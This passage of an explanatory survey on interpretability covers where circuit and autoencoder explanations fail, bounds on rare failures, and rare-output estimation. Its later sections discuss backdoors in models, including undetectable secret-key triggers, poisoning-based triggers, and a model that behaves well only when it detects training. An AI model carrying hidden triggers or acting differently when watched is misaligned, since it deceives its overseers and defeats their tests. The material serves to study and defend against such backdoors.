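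One objection is that researchers chose the concept the probe detects, and the model itself may have no general representation of "starts with S". It might handle common words such as "short" separately. The second ablation is evidence against this, because the probe's direction came from many different S words and the model relied on that same direction for "short".

Which inputs a latent skips also depends on the autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues studied a small language model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent activated on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't activate on either name, and each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the names, but its general latent for female names still activated on them. The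 language model was the same in all three cases, so it can't explain the difference.

If Gemma misspelled "short" and the probe also failed on it, the most likely explanation would be an exception in the network itself, meaning that the model doesn't represent that word's first letter. Both absorption metrics ignore words that the probe gets wrong, so a low absorption score doesn't show whether the network has exceptions of its own. If the probe failed but the model still spelled the word correctly, the model might be storing the letter in a form that the probe can't read.

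Someone who wants to know how a network behaves should therefore check a latent's exception against the network's outputs before reporting it. But if the latent is used to filter harmful requests, for example, the gap matters even if the model recognises the requests that get through. A probe may be safer where labelled examples exist. In Chanin and colleagues' tests on first letters, no autoencoder's latents performed as well as the probes.

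## On which inputs do circuit explanations fail?

A circuit explanation is the claim that a few of a model's components carry out a task and the rest don't matter. An exception is a describable group of inputs on which the other components do matter.

### How researchers test a circuit

The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification. GPT-2 small reads a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". According to the published explanation, some attention heads detect that "Tom" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining one, all without using the words "book" or "park".

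A common way to disable everything outside the circuit is resample ablation, which gives the other components' connections values from a different input:

1. Run the full model on the input x and record the probability of every possible next token.
2. Run it on a replacement input, such as the same text with three different names, and store each component's output.
3. Run it on x again, but send the stored values along every connection outside the circuit.
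4. Compare the resulting probabilities with those from step 1.

If the other components don't matter for x, the two sets of probabilities should be similar. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where P(t) is the full model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the circuit's, and the sum covers all tokens. It is zero if the probabilities are identical. If the model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is about −ln Q for that token. A divergence of 1 then means that the circuit gives the model's answer a probability of 37%, and a divergence of 5 means 0.7%.

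Researchers usually report the average divergence, which can hide an exception, as average scores for unit descriptions can. If the divergence is 8 on 2% of inputs and 0.3 on the rest, the average is only about 0.45.

### The worst cases among a million pairs

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked at the worst cases instead. It tested three published circuits on a million pairs each, made by pairing each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs. The first circuit performs indirect object identification. The second, the "docstring" circuit, comes from a small model and predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation will describe next. GPT-2 small uses the third, the "greater-than" circuit, to complete texts like "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" with a later year.

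The main test paired inputs and replacements freely, so the replacement could mention a different object and place. The original studies had changed less. For indirect object identification, for example, they changed only the names. A second test therefore used the original studies' pairing.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
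| Indirect object | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The circuit for indirect object identification did worst on an input in which Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when a romantic object appears.

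For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases had the same replacement input, a function with parameters such as "file" and "filename". The circuit often output "file" even though the word wasn't in the real input. This suggests that components outside the circuit carry information about parameter names. Because the failure depends on the replacement, these cases don't show that the circuit fails on a particular group of inputs.

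The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely number was the same as the model's. Its worst inputs were also predictable. After 1694, only the numbers 95 to 99 are possible, while a replacement ending in 01 allows almost any number, so information from the replacement can distort the circuit's output the most.

### A bound on high percentiles

The largest divergence in a sample may be well below the largest possible one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore derived an upper bound on high percentiles. The p-th percentile is the divergence that a share p of pairs do not exceed. To bound it, a tester draws n pairs independently, sorts their divergences from low to high, and takes the one at position

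k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉

where ε is a safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least k of the draws fall below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability p, so the number of such draws follows a binomial distribution. The probability that the bound holds is therefore the probability of at most k − 1 successes in n trials, which is at least

1 − exp(−2nε²)

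Bounding the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point and 95% confidence requires 1,049 pairs. The bound is then the sixth-largest divergence in the sample. The simpler exponential formula would require 59,915 pairs, so the exact calculation is worth doing.

The bound makes no assumptions about how the divergences are distributed, but it doesn't limit the divergence of the top 1% of pairs. An exception that makes up 0.5% of pairs could have any divergence without changing the 99th percentile much. The million pairs in the main test also aren't independent, because they reuse the same 1,000 inputs and 1,000 replacements. If they count as only 1,000 samples, confidence in the bound for the 99th percentile is about 93%.

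### How strong is the evidence for a romantic exception?

With free mixing, the indirect object circuit failed on nearly everything. Three-quarters of its pairs had a divergence above 4, so there was no large set of successes against which an exception could stand out. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free mixing by arguing that the published explanation gives objects and places no role, so changing them should be harmless. That is a good reason to doubt the explanation for all objects, rather than for a few exceptional ones.

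Some of the free-mixing divergences are also hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. In two of the ten worst cases, the circuit still ranked the right name first and gave it at least three times the probability of any other word. That would normally mean a divergence of around 1, but the listed values are above 13. The outputs listed for the original pairing are consistent with their divergences, so that test is a safer basis for conclusions.

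With the original pairing, the results look more like a rule with exceptions. Half of the pairs had a divergence below 0.42 and 95% were below 1.65, but a few were far higher. Eight of the ten listed worst cases involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, compared with about four expected by chance. This favours the romantic hypothesis, although the cases overlap, since someone called Rachel gives the object in four of them.

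The ten worst cases from free mixing fit another pattern better. In all of them, a man gives something to a woman, while the replacement contains only men's names. That pattern disappears with the original pairing. The dataset had only eight objects (the other five were a bone, a basketball, a computer, a drink and a snack), so "romantic" is a guess about what kisses and necklaces have in common. The circuit also did badly on some unromantic objects in certain places.

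Another small study suggests that individual objects may matter. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave the full GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the same kind. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 that mentioned one of seven other objects. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the model chose the wrong person. A latent labelled "cryptographic keys" was active on the failed prompts, but switching it off did not improve the model's answers.

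### Circuits that are right when the model is wrong

In the worst cases listed for indirect object identification, the circuit was usually wrong and the model was right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked for the reverse. They generated 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong one of the two names in 884 of them.

The published circuit was tested with mean ablation, which replaces the other attention heads' outputs with their averages over many prompts. The circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Because errors are rare, overall agreement was still almost 99%. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 85% of the model's errors, which means it explains how to do the task well but is a poor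 account of when the model fails.

Models often make errors when two answers are nearly tied and a slight disturbance could change the result. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. The circuit still matched 95% of the correct answers but only 15% of the errors. On some multiple-choice science questions, however, this control removed much of the gap between correct answers and errors.

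They then searched for attention heads to add to the circuit, each at a particular position in the text. The published circuit has 26 such entries, and the search added 63. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, agreement on errors rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar structure reached at most 41% on the errors, so the improvement didn't come simply from making the circuit larger.

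For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object word with information from "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 cases, which is direct evidence that object words can change the answer through components outside the published circuit. It doesn't show which property of the objects is responsible.

### New kinds of input

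These tests used inputs much like those researchers had used to find the circuits. An explanation can also match a model on every familiar input but fail on a new kind. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simplified copies of models, which researchers often study in place of the originals.

Friedman and colleagues trained small Transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, by comparing a vector for the current position with vectors for earlier positions. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions along which the vectors varied most in the training data.

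With just four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did badly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original handled well despite never seeing them in training. Friedman and colleagues kept directions that captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but probably lost finer details that mattered on harder inputs.

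A different simplification, which forced the model to attend only to the highest-scoring position, matched the original closely until brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs it did slightly better than the original, so someone relying on it would instead have overestimated the model.

The results for computer code were similar but less uniform. Simplified versions of models trained on Java matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that copies such names left 75% of those predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear gap. Testing only on Java would therefore miss much of the problem, because exceptions that arise only in other languages do not appear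 in that test.

Friedman and colleagues simplified small models one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger differences.

### Does one task have one circuit?

A circuit can also fail on a group of inputs because the model uses a different method for that group. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests how well a single circuit can score when this happens. The score is faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers. A circuit that scores 1 matches the full model, and one that scores 0 does no better than an empty circuit.

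A circuit found on addition problems scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and most of its connections were also in one or both of the circuits found on each task alone. A circuit can therefore score well on a mixed dataset even if the model uses two different mechanisms, neither of which explains the whole dataset.

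The same thing may happen within one task. The study compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as questions about the first box and questions about the eighth. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. The proposed remedy is to group examples by which connections matter for them, then find a circuit for each group.

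In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object prompt. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names. In the similarly sized Pythia-160M, the grouping depended more on the wording. The same attention head could receive different information in different groups, so the mechanism might change even when the list of components stayed the same.

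Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups with almost no connections in common. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

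That conclusion may be too strong, since circuits that look different can do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found 75 circuits for a copying task in five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but each generally worked across all the word groups. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

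They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy an answer from the prompt given one cue and to give a memorised answer given another. In these models, the method found circuits that differed in what they did as well as in their connections. Running each circuit on the other group's inputs is therefore a better test for a separate mechanism than comparing circuit diagrams.

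### Faithfulness on a single input

Looking for the inputs with the worst faithfulness scores seems a natural way to find exceptions, but Wu and colleagues show that it can mislead. For a single input, faithfulness is

(change in the circuit's preference) / (change in the model's preference)

where both changes are from the replacement input to the real one. If the model's preference hardly changes, the denominator is close to zero and the score can be extreme. Suppose the model's preference for the right answer rises by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. Faithfulness is 21, far from the ideal of 1, although the circuit is off by only 0.20. On another input, the model's preference rises by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.40. Faithfulness is now 0.5, which looks much better, but the gap has doubled.

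Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme scores in their data came from inputs with small denominators, so sorting inputs by this score would often turn up cases where the model's preference barely changed. It is better to sort by the unnormalised gap or by KL divergence, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did.

A good score on one input is weak evidence too. In one example, a circuit of 31 connections missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, but adding more connections raised the error to about 80. The smaller circuit probably came close by luck, because the effects of the missing connections cancelled out.

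Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise but doesn't guarantee a good choice of circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which, of two equally large circuits, the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new inputs.

### An exception or a wrong explanation?

A failure belongs in the explanation as an exception if the circuit works well elsewhere and someone can describe the failing inputs in a way that also fits new ones. The romantic hypothesis roughly meets the first condition with the original pairing. To check the second, a tester could keep the names and places the same and compare bracelets, roses and love letters with staplers, umbrellas and maps. If the circuit failed on the romantic objects and worked on the others, it would be useful to add "except with romantic objects" to the explanation. If it failed on staplers too, the tester would need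 a different description or a different circuit.

A circuit explanation also makes claims about the mechanism, and adding a clause about outputs may not correct them. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the signal that suppresses the repeated name, the original copying heads reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. This supports the published account of how the model copies a name, but contradicts the idea that objects play no part. Object words might influence the suppression signal on every prompt but change the answer on only a few. If so, the explanation should include that influence in the general mechanism, even though the wrong answers look like exceptions. Zhang and colleagues can't rule out this possibility because they traced the influence only on prompts that the model got wrong.

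When two mechanisms each handle a large share of the inputs, the description needs a branch for each, but sometimes there is no clear boundary between them. In the questions about boxes, the circuit for the first position scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth, and circuits generally transferred less well the further apart the positions were. Any cut-off between the rule and its exception would be arbitrary, so the explanation should describe how the mechanism changes with position.

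## How many tests would rule out a rare exception, and when is no number enough?

Someone who has no idea where a rule might fail can still test it on random inputs, then use simple arithmetic to work out how large an exception the tests would probably have found.

### The chance of missing an exception

Suppose a tester draws inputs independently from a distribution D, and an exception has mass m under D. Each draw misses the exception with probability 1 − m, so all n draws miss it with probability

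(1 − m)ⁿ

For the capital function, m is 12/195. The probability that none of ten random countries is in South America is (183/195)¹⁰, or about 53%. A tester needs 48 draws for a 95% chance of drawing a South American country, or 42 if they never draw the same country twice. With only 195 countries, they could also test every one and know for certain, but nobody can test every possible English text.

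The formula also works in reverse. If n tests have produced no failures, the tester can ask how large the failing region could be without making that result surprising. Setting (1 − m)ⁿ to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where the 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rule fails on at most 0.3% of inputs drawn from D. The approximation is a little too cautious for small samples. After ten clean tests it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

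Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.5 times as many tests, since the 3 in the bound becomes 4.6. But ruling out an exception that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. To rule out an exception with a mass of one in a million at 95% confidence, the tester needs about three million clean results.

The 95% describes the procedure. If the rule failed on more than 3/n of inputs, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular rule has no exception larger than 3/n also depends on how plausible such an exception was before testing, so it is not necessarily 95%.

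Drug researchers use the same bound for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. The bound then depends on the subgroup's sample size. If only 50 of 1,000 clean tests of a language model are in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese is 6%, which is one reason to choose tests by subgroup.

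### What the bound assumes

The tester has to recognise failures. "Undefined" is hard to miss, but if the capital function returned the largest city for South American countries, a tester might accept São Paulo as the capital of Brazil. If a tester notices only a share r of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(rn), which is 5/n when r is 60%. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports finding none.

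The draws also have to be independent. A thousand paraphrases of one question may amount to little more than one test. The percentile bound for circuits has the same weakness when many pairs share an input.

The most fragile assumption is that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the function will receive in use. Suppose a travel company tests the capital function on 3,000 queries from its European customers, who ask about South America once in 10,000 queries. The function has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, which would give the company an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the company then opens an office in Lima, where half the queries are about South America, the function will fail on half of that office's queries.

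A weaker bound can still hold after a milder change. If no input becomes more than k times as likely, no exception's probability can grow by more than a factor of k, so the new bound is 3k/n. For the office in Lima, k is at least 5,000, so the bound is at least 500% and rules out nothing. If some of the new inputs were impossible under the old distribution, no value of k is large enough. A malicious user is the extreme case, since someone who knows one failing input can submit it every time.

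Even without such a change, a widely used model can run on far more inputs than anyone tested. A failure with a probability of one in ten million would occur about 100 times in a billion queries.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Ruling out a mass of one in a billion takes about three billion clean tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether a much cheaper method could estimate such a probability. Given a model M, a distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output, the task is to estimate

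Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

If C marks the outputs that break a rule, this is the rule's overall failure rate, so it includes noise as well as exceptions.

Wu and Hilton were motivated partly by the possibility that a model might use clues to detect whether it is in training and behave well only if it is. Ordinary test inputs would then not trigger the exception. They suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible real-world input at least a tiny probability. The exception would have some probability under that distribution, but probably far too little for random tests to find it.

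The experiments used Transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or Python tokens. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token as the most likely next one. Each target token was chosen on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, as measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. If the event never occurs in a random sample of that size, the upper bound on its probability is about 1 in 22,000, which is too high to rule out any probability in the range.

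Importance sampling draws inputs from a second distribution, q, that makes the rare event more common, and then corrects for having done so. Each input x that produces the event counts as

p(x) / q(x)

instead of 1, where p(x) is its original probability. Suppose a tester of the capital function draws half of the countries from South America. Each South American country now has a probability of 1/24 instead of 1/195, so each failure counts as 24/195. About half the draws fail, so the average is about 12/195, which is the right answer. This is as precise as using about 15 times as many ordinary draws.

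That tester already knew where the function fails. To find a useful q without knowing this, Wu and Hilton used gradients, which estimate how much replacing a token would raise the target token's score. One method adjusts each position separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations such as two matching tokens at the end. Either method can return zero if it finds no input that produces the target.

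Activation extrapolation uses random inputs instead of looking for such an input. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's activations just before the output and splits each one into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.

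As a simplified example, suppose an output requires two internal conditions, each of which holds on one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven cases of each condition but almost certainly none where both hold. Multiplying the two rates gives the right answer, one in 100 million, if the conditions are independent, but the estimate will be too low if they tend to occur together.

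Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. The method that treats positions separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for an input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that output's probability as about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the function's output as random.

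### New scores and a new estimator

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs but changed how they scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton's score is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

with lower scores being better. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinity. To avoid infinite scores, Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone studying a real model would have no such probabilities to fit.

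Parulekar and Liu's replacement is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

A small positive ε keeps the penalty for a zero estimate finite. The exponent α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. The penalties are about the same when α is 1.5, and underestimates are penalized more when α is higher. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula reduces to Wu and Hilton's. At any of these settings, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. When averaging over tokens, Parulekar and Liu also weight the scores so that a given relative error counts about equally at one in 100,000 and at one in a billion.

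They also introduced a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and draw a large set of artificial activations from it.
2. Measure how far the target token's score is behind the leading token's in each one.
3. Discard the activations that are furthest behind and replace them with copies of the rest. Move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes them back below the current threshold.
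4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token leads, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If a tenth of the samples survive each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The method doesn't need to find a text that produces the target, but it depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far from typical activations. Parulekar and Liu chose a distribution with heavier tails than the normal distribution. In tuning, the normal distribution typically gave a loss about five times as high.

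With α at 1.5, the new estimator beat all of Wu and Hilton's methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. It probably looked better in the earlier study partly because the fitted curve reduced the effect of these failures.

With α at 2, activation extrapolation beat the new estimator. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and this scoring penalizes overestimates less than underestimates. An auditor looking for exceptions might reasonably accept that bias, since an underestimate can hide a failure while an overestimate leads to unnecessary checks. The new estimator was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token.

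The comparison is least reliable for the rarest tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a billion, it appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu expect the results to hold only for small models and single-token outputs until someone tests more realistic cases. They describe related work, also from 2026, by Rico Angell and colleagues, who estimate how often a model would give a harmful full-length answer to one fixed prompt. That method samples from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers and then reweights the results.

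Parulekar and Liu stress that their estimates do not certify that a model is safe. The 3/n bound is much weaker, but it applies to any function, provided the sampling assumptions hold. An estimate from activations can be badly wrong if the fitted distribution is wrong, and some of the artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text. A zero from importance sampling does not give an upper bound either, because the sampling may have missed the inputs that trigger the exception.

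### Exceptions that no efficient test will find

Some exceptions are rare because someone has hidden them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, an exception triggered with a secret key. Anyone with the key can get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as in the last digits of the amount. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own records, but those records would almost never contain a triggering application by chance.

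Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions exist, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will detect, whatever the training procedure. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

A black-box test here can run the model on any inputs, choosing each one based on earlier results, but has no access to the weights. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, a number the company can increase to make the backdoor harder to find. As that number increases, an efficient test's advantage in telling the altered model from an honest one shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial.

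This kind of backdoor is much harder to find than an exception that is merely rare. A tester may find a rare exception sooner by choosing inputs more cleverly, but no efficient strategy for choosing inputs has more than a negligible chance of finding this backdoor. A tester with unlimited time could still find it by trying every input.

Examples of failures don't help much either. Someone who has seen many ordinary applications alongside their triggering versions still can't efficiently make a new triggering version without the key.

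The theorem does not settle what someone could learn from the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from people who inspect the network, and they acknowledge that an inspector might discover that it exists. But the inspector could not efficiently find an input that triggers it. The bank could refuse to use the model, but could not list the applications it would wrongly approve.

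For a narrower class of models, they proved that no efficient method can tell that a model has a backdoor, even with all of its weights and training data. These models, like the wide learner in the Rules-and-Facts model, have a layer of random weights that training never changes. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. This second backdoor is easier to copy, because one triggering example reveals how to trigger it on other inputs. More recent work, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), has studied whether backdoors in deep networks can also be undetectable to someone who has the weights.

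Both theorems are about exceptions that someone plants deliberately. They show that no efficient testing procedure can be reliable for every possible model, but they don't imply that ordinary training is likely to produce such an exception.

### Catching the exception when it occurs

A defender might not need to find an exception in advance if they can recognise an input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a distribution and an original function, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a second function that differs from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which,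 with full access to the function they are given.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For a neural network, it is roughly the number of parameters.

The defender trains a fresh model on a modest sample of the suspect function's outputs and checks what it predicts for the input in question. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a billion. A sample of a million inputs has at most a 0.1% chance of including any altered output. If it includes none, the fresh model learns the original function, and an optimal learner would be wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs. The defender repeats this with several samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the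 suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

Rarity helps the defender in this game, although it makes an exception harder to find by testing. But ε would have to be well below one in a billion for a network with a billion parameters. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions stronger than the existence of one-way functions, that the defence is infeasible for functions in general if the defender has realistic computing power.

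The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the four authors did this work, doubts that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the construction in that proof. But ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* also warns that trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so an exception could be obscure without any cryptography. It also points out a weakness in the defence. The trigger in the game is chosen at random, but a model that behaves well only in training would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and a fresh model trained in the same way might do the same. However, a developer who can observe all of training has information that the defender in the game lacks.

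### Removing an exception without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts with remainders but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results.

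Suppose the user wants the remainder when 100 + 20 is divided by 113, and picks u = 50. The program should return 37 for 100 + 50, 83 for 20 − 50, and 7 for 37 + 83. The 7 is also the correct answer for 100 + 20, but the user never entered that pair, so an error on it wouldn't matter. One of the other three answers could be wrong, so the user repeats the process with different random numbers and takes the most common result.

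This works because the answers to other additions determine the one the user wants. The capital function has no such structure, so its answers for France and Japan don't help the user work out the capital of Peru. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their defences work when the correct answers are close to certain mathematical forms, such as linear functions or polynomials. The defences make no assumptions about the suspect model that the user can't check, but the guarantee fails if the user is wrong about the form of the correct answers.

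### Exceptions that enter through training data

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power to hide an exception. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model gets all its information about the trigger condition from the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples makes the model follow the condition on new inputs, then the training procedure can learn the condition from examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can use it to learn the condition too. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a condition that is too hard for anyone to learn.

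Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. After training with 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples without learning the exception, and both their models and the defender's were no better than chance on new lists.

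Half of all lists met the trigger condition in both versions, so these results don't show whether a rare exception could be found. The theorem also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone with only clean test results would not have.

Access to the weights can sometimes supply them. In another experiment, Kaneko used triggers that required up to ten particular strings in the same text, and an existing tool searched the model's weights for likely strings. The defender ran the model on texts containing these strings and used its responses as labels. For triggers with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels from the start. For three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

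## How can tests be chosen so that exceptions show up sooner?

A tester who draws countries at random needs 48 draws for a 95% chance of catching the capital function's exception, but trying one country from each of the six inhabited continents is certain to catch it. The inputs worth trying depend on how the description is wrong, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

### Tests inside and outside the hypothesis

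In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the triple 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and then tried triples that fitted the guess, such as 6, 8, 10. Wason kept answering yes, because his rule was "any increasing numbers". They could have discovered their mistake only by trying a triple that broke the guessed rule, such as 2, 4, 7. Psychologists took this as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

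Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that people were following a reasonable strategy that happened to fail on Wason's task. A positive test tries an input to which the hypothesis says the rule applies, and a negative test tries one to which it says the rule doesn't apply. Whether either kind can refute the hypothesis depends on how the set of inputs it covers, H, relates to the set where the rule really applies, R. There are five possibilities, shown here for a latent that is active on the names of countries outside South America:

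| Relation | Description of the latent | Tests that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| H equals R | "countries outside South America" | None |
| H is broader than R | "countries" | Positive |
| H is narrower than R | "African countries" | Negative |
| H and R partly overlap | "countries in the Americas" | Both |
| H and R have nothing in common | "rivers" | Both |

An omitted exception makes H broader than R, so only positive tests can expose it. Testing "banana" reveals nothing about South America, because the latent stays inactive, as the description "countries" predicts. The test must also fall in the exception region, which most positive tests don't. "France" and "Japan", for example, activate the latent whether or not the exception exists.

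Scientists often hear that they should try to disprove their hypotheses. Klayman and Ha point out that this can mean either testing cases that the hypothesis excludes or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. These are the same cases in Wason's task, but they differ when the hypothesis omits an exception.

A tester who doesn't know how H and R are related can still estimate which kind of test is likelier to find an error. Suppose a unit is active on a share t of all inputs and the description marks a share h. Let e₊ be the chance that a random positive test reveals an error, and e₋ the chance that a random negative test does. Counting the active inputs inside and outside the description gives

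e₊ = 1 − t/h + e₋(1 − h)/h

If the description is about the right size, then h = t and the formula reduces to

e₊ = e₋(1 − t)/t

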